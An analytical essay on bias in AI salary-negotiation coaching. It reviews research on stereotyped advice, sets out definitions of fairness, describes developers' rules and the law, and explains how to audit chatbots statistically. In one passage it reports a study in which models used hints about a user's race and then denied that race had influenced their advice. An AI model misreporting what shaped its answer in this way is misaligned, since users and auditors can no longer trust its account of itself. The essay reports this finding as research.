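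Models may exaggerate group differences most when they predict what a group thinks. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Llama on free association. When the models answered as an individual with a given identity, a classifier could rarely identify the group from their answers, except on questions about personality. When GPT-4o mini predicted how a group would answer, the classifier identified the group with over 90% accuracy in several domains, far more often than it could from people's own answers. These were not coaching tasks, but the results suggest that a chatbot guessing what women want from a job may overstate how much their preferences differ from men's.

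### Preferences and hidden prices

The most plausible defence of giving women a different list of employment terms is that women, on average, care more about flexibility. In *Screening Women Out?*, Jalal (2026) tested how much this preference depends on knowing what a job pays. The study used Pakistan's largest job site, where about 55% of advertisements did not state a salary. Large firms paid more for similar jobs, offered less flexibility and were more likely to hide their pay. Only 11% of surveyed job-seekers believed hidden salaries were higher than posted ones.

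In the main experiment, which covered 20,088 jobs at 8,906 firms, the site required a random selection of advertisements to show the salary and let employers choose for the rest. When large firms had to show pay, women's applications to them rose by 95% and men's by 59%, although the firms had not changed their pay or flexibility. When pay was hidden, advertisements offering remote work drew 167% more applications from women than similar ones without it, and 67% more from men. When the site required salaries, the figure for women was 82 percentage points lower, while the decline for men was small and not significant.

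Jalal also ran a survey experiment that varied pay and remote work independently, with about 440 job-seekers. When large firms' pay was hidden, women were 13.2 percentage points more likely to choose a remote job than an on-site one. At the highest pay level shown, the difference was 6.9 points and not statistically significant.

Jalal concludes that women turn to flexibility when they can't see pay, and do not prefer it to higher wages. The data support a more modest conclusion, that showing pay made the preference smaller but did not remove it. A difference of 6.9 points is still about half of 13.2, and with only about 245 women, the survey could easily have missed a real preference. In the actual advertisements, remote work still attracted about 85% more applications from women after salaries became visible.

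Other evidence on the size of the preference is mixed. In a policy brief on the same research, Jalal (2026) notes that women would have to value family-friendly terms at about 30% of their pay for this preference to explain the whole wage gap, while experiments put the value at 8% at most. But in *Sorting of Working Parents into Family-Friendly Firms* (2025), which uses Korean administrative data, family-friendly benefits account for 35% of the pay gap between mothers and fathers, and adjusting for them reduces it from about 27% to 18%. This shows that such benefits can go with lower pay, which a coach should mention, but not that mothers knew this when they chose them.

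Born and colleagues cite Jalal for the claim that gender differences in preferences shrink when people see the long-term cost in pay. This claim goes beyond the experiment, which showed people current salaries. The experiment also concerned job applications, not negotiation, in a country where only 24% of women are in the labour force. The result is still relevant to coaching. A chatbot that moves remote work up a woman's list of priorities without saying what it might cost her in pay puts her in much the same position as the women who could not see the salaries.

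### Telling a stereotype from personalisation

Some users want a coach to consider their identity, so ignoring it altogether is not the answer either. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a chatbot should use a person's identity only when that person wants it to, and should always say when it has done so. In the study, seven models recommended universities or neighbourhoods to American users. Some users stated their race and asked the model to keep it in mind. Others only hinted at it, through their dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, and the rest gave no sign of it. The researchers then measured what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

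The models used the hints as well as the explicit requests, and often denied it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were 12.5% Black on average to Black users who gave no sign of their race. When users had revealed their race, the average was 17.1% if the model afterwards denied that race had mattered and 36.5% if it admitted that it had. Users therefore can't reliably check for stereotyping by asking the chatbot.

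Some of these denials may have been partly true. In one of the study's examples, a student volunteers with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. A human adviser might suggest a historically Black university because of that interest and honestly say that the student's race played no part. The personas in the audit by Born and colleagues had only a gender, an age and a job, so the difference in advice is much easier to call a stereotype.

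A model can personalise advice badly even when users explicitly ask for it. When Black users asked Llama 3.1 70B to consider their race, it recommended neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study. The model recommended a few familiar places, although these users' preferences could vary widely.

The study also weakens the case for removing every cue. Answers to users who gave no sign of their race were close to those white users got, so other users had to say more about themselves to get advice that suited them equally well. A coach that gets no gender cues might likewise treat men as the default and rarely mention parental leave to anyone. Born and colleagues compared only women with men, so their results can't show what the models recommend when they have no sign of the user's gender.

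Kantharuban and colleagues reject personalisation as an excuse for bias. They want users to know when a chatbot has inferred their identity and to control how it uses that information. By this standard, a woman invites advice about gender if she writes that her manager has turned down two female colleagues and asks how to handle him, but not if her name merely appears in her email signature.

### A decision about asking for more

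A simple calculation shows how much a coach would need to know. Suppose a candidate can accept an offer or ask for more. Asking gains her $10,000 with probability 0.5 and brings a penalty of $20,000 with probability 0.1. The penalty could be a withdrawn offer or a manager who later passes her over. On average, asking is worth:

*0.5 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = $3,000*

For a second candidate, the probability of the penalty is 0.3 and everything else is the same. Asking costs her $1,000 on average, so a loyal adviser would tell the first candidate to ask and the second to accept. If the penalty were only $10,000, both should ask.

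| Candidate | Probability of a penalty | Value of asking if the penalty is $20,000 | Value of asking if the penalty is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | +$3,000 | +$4,000 |
| Second | 0.3 | −$1,000 | +$2,000 |

The other quantities matter just as much. With the $20,000 penalty, asking makes sense for the second candidate if her chance of success is above 60%. If the $10,000 is a raise that lasts three years and the penalty happens once, asking is worth $9,000. The calculation assumes that she cares only about the average result. Someone with rent due and no other offer might reasonably refuse a gamble worth $3,000 on average.

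A chatbot seldom has any of these figures, and the backlash experiments don't provide them for a particular manager. The employer knows the budget, and the user may know how her manager has treated other people and whether she has another offer.

Even the correct average for women can lead to the wrong advice. Suppose one woman in five is like the first candidate and the other four are like the second. The average probability of a $20,000 penalty is 0.26, and asking costs women $200 on average. A coach who knew only this would advise every woman to accept, and one in five would give up $3,000. A coach who could distinguish the two groups by asking a few questions would gain women $600 more on average than that advice would.

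### Market value, opening ask, tactics and terms

When a user asks what a job pays, a chatbot has no good reason to tailor the answer to the user's gender or ethnicity, because the job's market value does not depend on who is asking. Pay information is also becoming easier to find. According to *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, recent state laws in the United States raised the share of job postings with salary information by 30 percentage points, and wages rose by 1.3% to 3.6%. If a user wants to know what women in the job earn, the chatbot can give that figure separately.

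The opening ask is a harder case because the best figure depends partly on how the employer will react. A loyal adviser might suggest a lower figure to someone with a hostile manager and no alternative. But the adviser can infer little about a woman's manager from her gender alone, and a lower request reduces what she can gain. A chatbot that raises a woman's figure to make up for the pay gap, as o3 did in one blogger's test, is also relying on a group average, and its advice could hurt a woman whose employer has little room to pay more.

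The case for tailoring is much stronger for tactics, because relational accounts have worked in experiments. Bowles and Babcock (2013), in *How Can Women Escape the Compensation Negotiation Dilemma?*, also found that conforming to the feminine stereotype was not enough. But a coach doesn't have to reserve relational accounts for women, since Bowles considers it good advice for any negotiator to present a request in terms the other side will find legitimate. A chatbot could offer everyone both a direct and a relational version, explain that the evidence of backlash is stronger for women, and let the user choose.

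AI coaches have the least need to guess from gender when advising on employment terms, because users know what they want. In the four-model experiment by Born and colleagues, the odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, while the odds for equity were about 0.6 times as high. The best defence of such differences is that a woman planning to have children may be glad of a reminder about parental leave, but so may a man. A coach can mention leave to both, explain what it might cost in pay, and ask how much it matters to them.

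### One user and millions of users

Advice that is best for one woman can be bad for women as a group. If the second candidate accepts her offer, she avoids an expected loss of $1,000 and hardly affects anyone else. But if a chatbot tells a million women to do the same, managers will get used to women who don't negotiate, and those who do will stand out more. Born and colleagues also warn that small differences in advice could add up when a chatbot repeats them across millions of conversations.

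A chatbot that only copies the existing gap between men's and women's salary requests is not neutral if that gap is shrinking, because it could slow the change considerably. As an invented example, suppose women's opening requests are $4,000 below men's, and the gap would shrink by a quarter each year without AI. If half of all women instead follow a chatbot that reproduces last year's gap, the average gap shrinks by only an eighth each year. After five years, it is about $2,050 instead of $950. If the chatbot gave these women the same figures as men, the gap would be only about $30. No study has measured such a feedback loop in salary advice.

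This does not entitle a coach to sacrifice one user's interests for those of others. The women who ask first may be penalized, even if Sandberg is right that bias will fade as more women negotiate well. A chatbot that pushed the second candidate to ask in order to help future women would be spending $1,000 of her money without her consent. It could instead tell her that asking might help other women and let her decide whether that matters to her.

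An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, questions whether such individual strategies help women as a group. It argues that *Lean In* equips individual women, often white, straight and highly educated ones, to adapt to the existing system without changing it. The same criticism could apply to relational accounts. But a widely used chatbot differs from a book or a human coach because its developer can change the advice for every user at once.

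Giving everyone the same advice does not guarantee equal results either. If a chatbot told both candidates in the example to ask, one would gain $3,000 on average and the other would lose $1,000. In the Thai trial of negotiation training, men reported higher pay after the course, but women reported no gain. These unequal results are the best objection to treating all users identically. The objection is strongest against scripts such as "say that you deserve it", which would work equally well for everyone only if every manager reacted to every speaker in the same way.

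But unequal effects can also narrow a gap. In Jalal's experiment, women and men saw the same salaries, and women's applications to large firms increased more than men's. The suggested salaries on Hired.com had a similar effect on what women requested. In both cases, people learned a fact about pay and could use it without knowing how a manager would react to them.

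## What should a fair coach be required to do?

A fair coach should give everyone the same information about pay, ask users what they want before ranking employment terms, and let gender or ethnicity change its advice only for a reason the user can see. These rules follow from the case for telling users about bias instead of quietly adjusting for it. But a developer has to define them precisely enough to train and test a model, and the usual definitions of fairness conflict with one another. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle the hard cases, and discrimination law mostly concerns employers, not candidates' advisers.

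### Four definitions of fair advice

The strictest definition is counterfactual invariance, which requires an answer to stay the same when only the user's group changes. Let *x* be everything else in the request, such as the job, the city and the user's experience, and let *g* and *g′* be two groups. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so the requirement applies to the probability of each possible answer *y*:

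*P(y | x, g) = P(y | x, g′)*

A woman and a man who send the same request should have the same chance of being told "$140,000" and the same chance of seeing equity at the top of the list.

A developer can check this rule without knowing the best answer, which is a great advantage for questions like the opening ask. But this also means that a coach that gives everyone the same terrible advice passes. The rule also applies only to requests that are otherwise identical, so a coach could still perpetuate past underpayment by basing its figure on the user's last salary.

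A looser definition allows answers to differ when a stated need or a documented fact justifies it. A user who mentions that she is pregnant should hear about parental leave. An American applicant who wears a hijab may need to know that employers must make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, which doesn't apply to someone who just wants to wear a baseball cap. Deciding which facts count is difficult. Women's average salary requests should not count, because they have little bearing on what would be best for one user.

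Another standard is equal quality of help, which allows answers to differ as long as they are equally useful to the people who get them. If *q* is a score for how well an answer serves a user, the average *q* should be the same for each group. This standard is probably closest to what users want from a coach, but the scores depend on the grader's judgment. A grader who thinks women should be cautious will give high marks to cautious advice for women.

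The most ambitious definition requires equal expected outcomes, meaning that similar women and men who follow the advice end up with the same pay on average. But pay depends on the employer as well as the coach.

### One salary question

An invented example shows how these definitions conflict. A woman and a man with the same qualifications each have an offer of $130,000 and ask a chatbot how much to request. Both will negotiate with the same biased manager, who grants men half of the extra money they ask for and women 40%. He refuses to negotiate at all if a man asks for more than $150,000 or a woman for more than $140,000.

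| Advice | Man asks for | Woman asks for | Man's salary | Woman's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same high figure | $150,000 | $150,000 | $140,000 | $130,000 |
| Same cautious figure | $140,000 | $140,000 | $135,000 | $134,000 |
| Best figure for each | $150,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 | $134,000 |
| Equal salaries | $138,000 | $140,000 | $134,000 | $134,000 |

The first two rows satisfy counterfactual invariance, but giving both people the high figure costs the woman $4,000 compared with the best advice for her, and giving both the cautious figure costs the man $5,000 compared with the best advice for him. Giving each of them their best figure helps them equally in the sense that neither could do better, but he gains $10,000 and she gains $4,000. The coach can equalise their salaries only by giving the man worse advice, which costs him $6,000 and brings her nothing.

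The looser rule's requirements depend on what the coach knows. If the woman has revealed only her name, the coach has no evidence about this manager and should give her the same figure as the man. If she writes that the manager stopped negotiating with two women who asked for more than $140,000, the coach can suggest $140,000 and explain why.

A real coach almost never knows a manager's limits, so it could not work out the last two rows. This is a practical argument for making invariance the default and allowing exceptions only when the coach tells the user its reasons, so that the user can dispute them.

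### Can models tell when groups differ?

Exceptions are useful only if a model can recognise them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They argue that fairness research too often treats every difference between groups as bias. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests they reviewed, 32 were based on the assumption that a model should treat all groups alike.

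The researchers built eight tests, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of the questions. Four tests concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, or when American law lets an employer consider religion. The other four concern values, such as whether a stereotype does more harm when it is about one group than another. People can reasonably reject the values behind these questions, so the researchers advise against averaging the eight results.

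They calculated two scores. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions that call for a distinction. Contextual awareness falls when a model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Suppose a model draws the correct distinction on 700 of the 1,000 questions that call for one, and an unwarranted distinction on 300 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 700/1,000, or 0.7, and its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 300), also 0.7. Guessing would give about 0.33 on both.

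The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but were no better at difference awareness.

The most useful result for a developer is that telling models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness, even on factual questions. Wang, Phan and colleagues tried four such prompts on three of the larger models and saw this drop in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged attention to group differences led the models to draw more distinctions, including some where none was warranted.

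Telling a coach to ignore gender might therefore make its salary figures more equal but also lead it to deny that women face any backlash. But the researchers didn't ask the models for advice, and the models are two years old. They also warn that multiple-choice results may not carry over to other uses. Their study is a good reason to check for this side effect, but it can't show that current coaches have it.

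### What the developers' own rules leave open

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its fairness section has the highest authority, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. When helping people make decisions, a model shouldn't "discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it. This is counterfactual invariance with an exception for justified differences. In the section's example, a model has to give the same proof the same score whether the student is named Mike or Maria.

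The example is easy because a proof has a correct score. For an opening ask, much depends on what the context "requires", which the section does not define beyond mentioning age restrictions. One developer might count the average backlash against women as context, while another might count only what the user has reported about her own manager.

The factual parts of an answer should not change with the wording of the question, so a user who writes in African American Vernacular English should get the same market figure as anyone else. Under the Model Spec, models should also avoid unnecessary assumptions, such as calling an unknown nurse "her", though that example concerns someone the user mentions rather than the user. This rule is only a guideline, the weakest level of authority, so context or a user's history can override it. In OpenAI's own products, personalisation may override guidelines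 but not higher-level rules. A stored memory that the user is a woman could therefore affect what a model assumes about her, but it should not affect whether the model treats her fairly.

OpenAI counts withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. Read strictly, this would require a coach to admit that it had lowered a figure because of the user's gender. OpenAI also says models should help people make their own decisions. In one example, a user wants to resign the next day, and the model first points out that this could delay a plan to buy a home that the user had mentioned earlier. The example does not settle whether a model may guess at a goal, such as having children, that the user has never mentioned.

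OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The updates mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and the notes mention no change to the fairness rule. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 text of the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic publishes a similar document for its own models, *Claude's Constitution*. The company warns in it that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals, and promises to be open about the differences. Anthropic says the document helps Claude handle trade-offs such as the one between honesty and compassion. According to a passage in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, honesty is "even more crucial" for Claude because its influence on society differs from any human's. That supports a frank answer to a woman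 who asks about backlash, but it does not settle whether a coach should raise the subject with someone who hasn't asked.

An older set of Anthropic's principles, which Colwell reproduces in *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic's Claude Is Built?*, included a rule that the model should prefer answers with "fewer stereotypes or other harmful generalizing statements". Anthropic adapted this rule from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from Google's DeepMind. It would count against an answer claiming that women prefer flexibility to money. But it could easily miss a list that puts parental leave above equity, because no line in the list makes a general claim about women. Google does not appear to have published an equally detailed rulebook for its current Gemini models.

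### What the law covers

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act covers employers, employment agencies and unions, so it normally doesn't apply to a chatbot that only advises candidates. A job-matching service that also coaches its users might count as an employment agency. Other laws cover services more generally. Section 1981, a federal law, bars racial discrimination in contracts, and California's Unruh Act bars businesses from discriminating by sex or race. A paying user could argue that she received a worse service because of her sex or race, but it is unclear whether a lower suggested salary would be enough.

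European law may reach further, because EU directives prohibit discrimination by sex and by race in access to vocational guidance, which could plausibly include AI coaching. The directives also cover many goods and services, though it is less clear how they apply to a free chatbot.

The EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk if employers use them to select candidates or to decide on promotions and dismissals. This category does not include advice to candidates, though a chatbot must still be identified as an AI. The same model could therefore be subject to strict requirements when an employer uses it to score a woman's CV, but very few when she asks it what salary to request.

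Any new duty would also have to fall on the right company. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes providers, who make a general system available, from deployers, who build it into a product. Its definitions largely match those in the AI Act. In coaching, usually only the provider can retrain a model that suggests lower salaries to women. The deployer can connect the coach to job advertisements and decide which questions it asks first.

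### Candidate rules and their costs

#### The same pay benchmark for everyone

Using the same benchmark for every user is the easiest rule to defend, and pay transparency laws make it easier to follow. Several American states, including California, Colorado and New York, require many employers to include a salary range in job advertisements. An EU directive, which member states had to write into national law by June 2026, entitles applicants to know the starting salary or range in time to negotiate. It also bars employers from asking about past pay.

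A coach can therefore begin by looking up the advertised range or asking the user for it, because the employer's figure is better evidence than a model's guess. If no range is published, the coach can use official wage statistics or advertisements for similar jobs, and name its source.

Bias can return when the coach chooses a figure within the pay range. If an advertisement offers $120,000 to $150,000, a coach could still suggest $130,000 to a woman and $145,000 to a man. The developer needs a second rule that ties the figure to experience and skills. Very wide ranges are less useful, and a shared benchmark doesn't correct low pay in occupations where most workers are women. The direct disadvantages for users are small, mainly a slower answer and sometimes a figure that fits an unusual job badly.

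#### Priorities before rankings

Models are poor at inferring what people want. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 simulated users who revealed their preferences only indirectly, for example in an email they wanted the chatbot to improve. Leading models gave answers that suited the user only 37% to 48% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time on multiple-choice questions with four options.

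The models were worse at guessing preferences that went against the stereotype for that kind of user, so they may be especially likely to guess wrong about a woman who cares most about equity. A language model created these users and helped classify their preferences as stereotypical or not, so real people may differ. Even so, the result supports asking users about their preferences instead of guessing.

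This adds a step, and someone who wants a quick answer may not reply. In its guidelines, OpenAI also tells models to attempt an answer in most cases and ask questions alongside it. A coach could do both by giving everyone the same list of terms in a fixed order, with a note on what each is typically worth, and then asking which ones matter most, though a full list would be long.

#### Warnings about bias

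A coach that mentions backlash only when asked can miss the users who know least about the risk, because they are the least likely to ask. Waiting to be asked does keep answers short and avoid discouraging people. Warning only women would break counterfactual invariance and leave out the men whom evaluators have penalised for negotiating.

Warning everyone at length also has drawbacks. The Thai negotiation course left women more likely to expect a bad reaction from employers, and a coach that dwells on backlash could likewise put people off asking. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone, in one sentence, that some managers react badly to requests and that the coach can explain what is known about bias if they want details.

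#### Disclosure

Requiring a coach to disclose when a user's identity has shaped its answer would let the user correct the answer. A sentence such as "I put parental leave first because you mentioned that you are a woman" is easy to challenge. It might also embarrass the developer into removing the assumption.

Kantharuban and colleagues found that models can't reliably report what influenced them, which weakens this disclosure rule. A false assurance that identity played no part could be worse than saying nothing. Disclosure also doesn't excuse a bad assumption, since a woman who is told why parental leave comes first on her list still has to reorder it herself. Disclosure works best as a supplement to a rule against using identity without a good reason.

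### A sample answer

Suppose a woman has an offer and asks whether she will be penalised for negotiating because she is a woman. A coach that followed these rules could write:

> Possibly, but I can't tell you how likely that is with this manager. In experiments, people often liked a woman less after she asked for more money, and sometimes they liked a man less too. Most of these experiments measured first impressions, not withdrawn offers. When women on one hiring site for engineers began asking for about 3% more, companies bid more for them, with no clear drop in final job offers. I wouldn't lower your figure because of this. I'd start from the advertised salary range and your experience. Giving a reason that matters to the employer as well as to you may help, but you don't have to if it feels wrong. Do you know how this manager has reacted when other people asked for more, and do you have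 another offer?

The answer discusses gender because she asked about it, and a man who asked the same question should get almost the same text. Her replies to the two questions at the end could justify different tactics or even a lower request, but her gender alone could not.

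## How can fair coaching be tested?

An auditor can test a coach by sending it matched requests from invented women and men. A convincing test also needs several kinds of cue, a measure for every part of the answer, and enough answers to show that any remaining gap is small. A coach could still pass by treating everyone alike while ignoring what they want, so some tests have to go beyond matched requests. OpenAI published a fairness test for its chatbots in 2024, but it measures harmful stereotypes and would probably miss much of what Born and colleagues found.

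### A test procedure

1. Collect real coaching requests and write several versions of each, because small changes in wording can matter. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, describe a user who asks ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared.

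2. Decide how much each request reveals. Tonneau and colleagues gave the job, company, location, education and experience in every salary request, so race and gender had no legitimate bearing on the answer. A second set of requests should leave most of this out, because many real users say little about themselves.

3. Signal identity in several ways, such as a name, a stated gender and an earlier conversation, since audits that use different cues often disagree. Each group needs many names, or one unusual name could decide the result. Weeber and colleagues used five names per group in five phrasings, while Tonneau and colleagues took 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists.

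4. Send every request without any cue as well. This baseline shows whether the coach lowers its figure for women, raises it for men, or both.

5. Repeat each request many times in new conversations, and record the model version, the settings and any refusals. Weeber and colleagues left out the roughly 1% of answers that did not fit the requested format. That is harmless if the failures are spread evenly, but a coach that refuses one group more often is treating that group differently.

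6. Write down the measures and thresholds in advance, and report each cue separately. If women get $1,000 less when they state their gender and $1,000 more when only a name reveals it, the average gap is zero and describes neither case.

A product's real female and male users may have different jobs and ask different questions, so comparing the advice they received, though easier, may not isolate the effect of gender. In a hiring study described by Knowledge at Wharton, a standard comparison of outcomes between groups was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers got clearer results by changing only names and pronouns in otherwise identical applications.

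A company that builds a coaching product is well placed to run the test because it knows what its users ask. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* recommends that such companies evaluate fairness at several levels and disclose how they personalise answers. It also recommends that the providers of the underlying models study how their development decisions affect fairness, which outsiders can rarely do.

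### Measuring every part of the answer

For salaries, the basic measure is the difference between the average figures for women and men. The auditor should also record the width of any suggested range. In the four-model experiment by Born and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges were $60,596 wide on average for men and $53,704 for women. Its targets were $15,915 higher on average for men, and if each range were centred on its target, the top of the range would be about $19,400 higher. GPT-5.4-mini's ranges differed much less, averaging $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women.

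For employment terms, the auditor can count how many answers mention a term or place it near the top of the list, then calculate an odds ratio. In the same experiment, the odds ratio for women compared with men was 2.32 for remote or hybrid work and 1.61 for flexible hours. If remote work were in the top five for half of the men, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it was in the top five for 70% of the women.

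The count has to include unusual terms, because an audit that tracked only common benefits would have found almost no gender difference. When the model answered freely, standard terms such as health and retirement benefits appeared about equally often in advice to women and men, but 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

Tone is harder to measure. Word lists are quick to apply, but they can misclassify a friendly "we" as confidence. A better method is to have two people code each draft for specific features, such as whether it states a figure, gives a reason, apologises or asks permission. They should work separately and without knowing the user's group, and the auditor should check that they agree more often than they would by chance. If 90% of drafts state a figure, two coders who each said "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of drafts, so actual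 agreement of 91% would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

None of these measures shows whether the advice is good. To find out, the auditor could ask negotiation experts to rate how useful each answer would be to someone with the same offer, again without knowing the user's gender. The auditor would first have to remove names and phrases like "as a woman". Blinding stops experts from rewarding caution only when the user is a woman, though they may still guess the user's gender from a list that starts with childcare. To check whether experts have this bias, the auditor could show the same answer to some of them as advice to Emma and to others as advice to Liam.

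### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers depends on how much they vary and how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

*n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ / δ)²*

Here *n* is the number of answers per group, *σ* is their standard deviation and *δ* is the gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a true gap of *δ* four times out of five. With a standard deviation of $10,000 and a gap of $1,000, the auditor needs about 1,570 answers per group. A gap of $500 takes four times as many, about 6,280.

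An auditor needs far fewer answers to detect larger gaps. In the experiment by Born and colleagues, the four models' salary gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 800 answers per group to detect the smallest gap and about 50 to detect the largest.

The standard deviation in the formula should describe answers to the same request. If the auditor pools answers for nurses, lawyers and engineers and the standard deviation rises to $30,000, the required number of answers rises ninefold to about 14,100. Comparing women and men within each request avoids this increase. But sending a single request 1,570 times would show only how the coach treats one job, so it is better to send, for example, 157 different requests ten times each for each group.

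### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a coach treats women and men equally, because the test may simply have been too small. To show equality in any useful sense, the auditor needs an equivalence test. She first chooses a margin, the largest gap she would accept, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

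The table shows three invented audits in which men got $500 more on average. The standard deviation is $10,000 and the margin is $1,000.

| Answers per group | 90% confidence interval for the gap | Significantly different from zero (5% level)? | Shown to be under $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$1,826 to $2,826 | No | No |
| 1,570 | −$87 to $1,087 | No | No |
| 5,000 | $171 to $829 | Yes | Yes |

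A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" after the first audit, even though a gap of $2,500 would still be plausible. The difference in the third audit is significant, but the result is far more reassuring for users. For an 80% chance of passing this equivalence test, an auditor needs about 1,710 answers per group if she expects no gap, and about 4,950 if the true gap is $500.

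People have to choose the margin, because statistics can't determine it. They should decide before seeing the results whether a $1,000 difference on a $150,000 salary is tolerable. Without a margin, a very large audit will flag almost every difference. In the ranking experiment by Born and colleagues, all of the 25 employment terms except wellness programmes differed significantly between women and men.

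#### Many comparisons

An audit with 25 terms also produces false alarms. If the coach treated everyone identically and each test had a 5% error rate, the auditor would expect 1.25 significant differences by chance. If the tests were independent, she would have a 72% chance of finding at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Born and colleagues used. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.2%. For a measure like salary, keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about twice as many answers.

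The correction matters less for an auditor who wants to show that a coach is fair on every term. All 25 equivalence tests must then succeed, so adding tests makes it harder to pass them all by luck.

### OpenAI's first-person fairness test

Eloundou and colleagues use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the user, as opposed to fairness towards people a system judges, such as job applicants. They collected 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, covering 66 common tasks, and had six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, answer them for users with different names. They put the name either in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a profile that users can write about themselves.

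GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs, without being shown which user each answer was for. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. Random variation produces both harmful and reverse stereotypes, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of harmful ones. For example, if women and men each get engineering projects half the time and education projects the other half, 25% of pairs will fit the stereotype and 25% will reverse it, for a net rate of zero.

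In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Among individual tasks, the rate was highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

Post-training seems to have reduced gender stereotyping. The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks, including career advice, cover letters and performance reviews, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning. This is evidence against post-training being the main source of gender bias, at least for stereotypes that a judge can recognise.

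#### What this test would miss in coaching

A rate below 0.1% does not contradict the salary audits, because most chats have nothing to do with careers and the judge compares one pair of answers at a time. In the first experiment by Born and colleagues, the man would get the higher salary in about 61 of 100 random pairs and the woman in the other 39. If the judge counted every higher figure for a man as a harmful stereotype and every higher figure for a woman as the reverse, the net rate would be 22%. If it treated such differences as trivial, the rate would be zero.

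OpenAI's instructions make the second result more likely. OpenAI tells the judge to report no stereotype when differences are minor, and gives "the same content presented in a different order" as an example. But when the advice is a list of employment terms in order of priority, changing the order changes the advice. A coach could move equity down every woman's list and still do well on this test.

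#### Can a model judge fairly?

A model used as a judge may share the bias it is supposed to detect. When Eloundou and colleagues at first told GPT-4o which group each answer was for, it classified nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. Bias can also favour women. In the hiring study described by Knowledge at Wharton, 11 models rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher than white men with identical applications. If a judge with that tendency were shown the user's gender, it might score advice to women too generously and so hide a real difference in quality.

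The table shows how closely three judges' ratings of stereotypes matched the average human rating. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that AI judges from other companies agreed with people no better than GPT-4o did. This is true overall, but for Hispanic names Llama's correlation with human ratings was twice GPT-4o's. The samples were small, so the difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to use more than one judge and to check each against people separately for every group. GPT-4o found fewer racial than gender stereotypes, but this result is less reliable because it was worse at recognising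 racial ones.

### What OpenAI's system cards report now

OpenAI said in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that it had added the method to its standard evaluations and that the results would inform decisions about releases. A version of the method appears in the company's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests. In this version, a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. The test has over 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini.

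GPT-4o is still the judge. OpenAI divides the score by 10 to estimate bias in ordinary use because it assumes the prompts are about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. The card gives one overall score per model and no separate result for career advice, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 coaches women and men equally.

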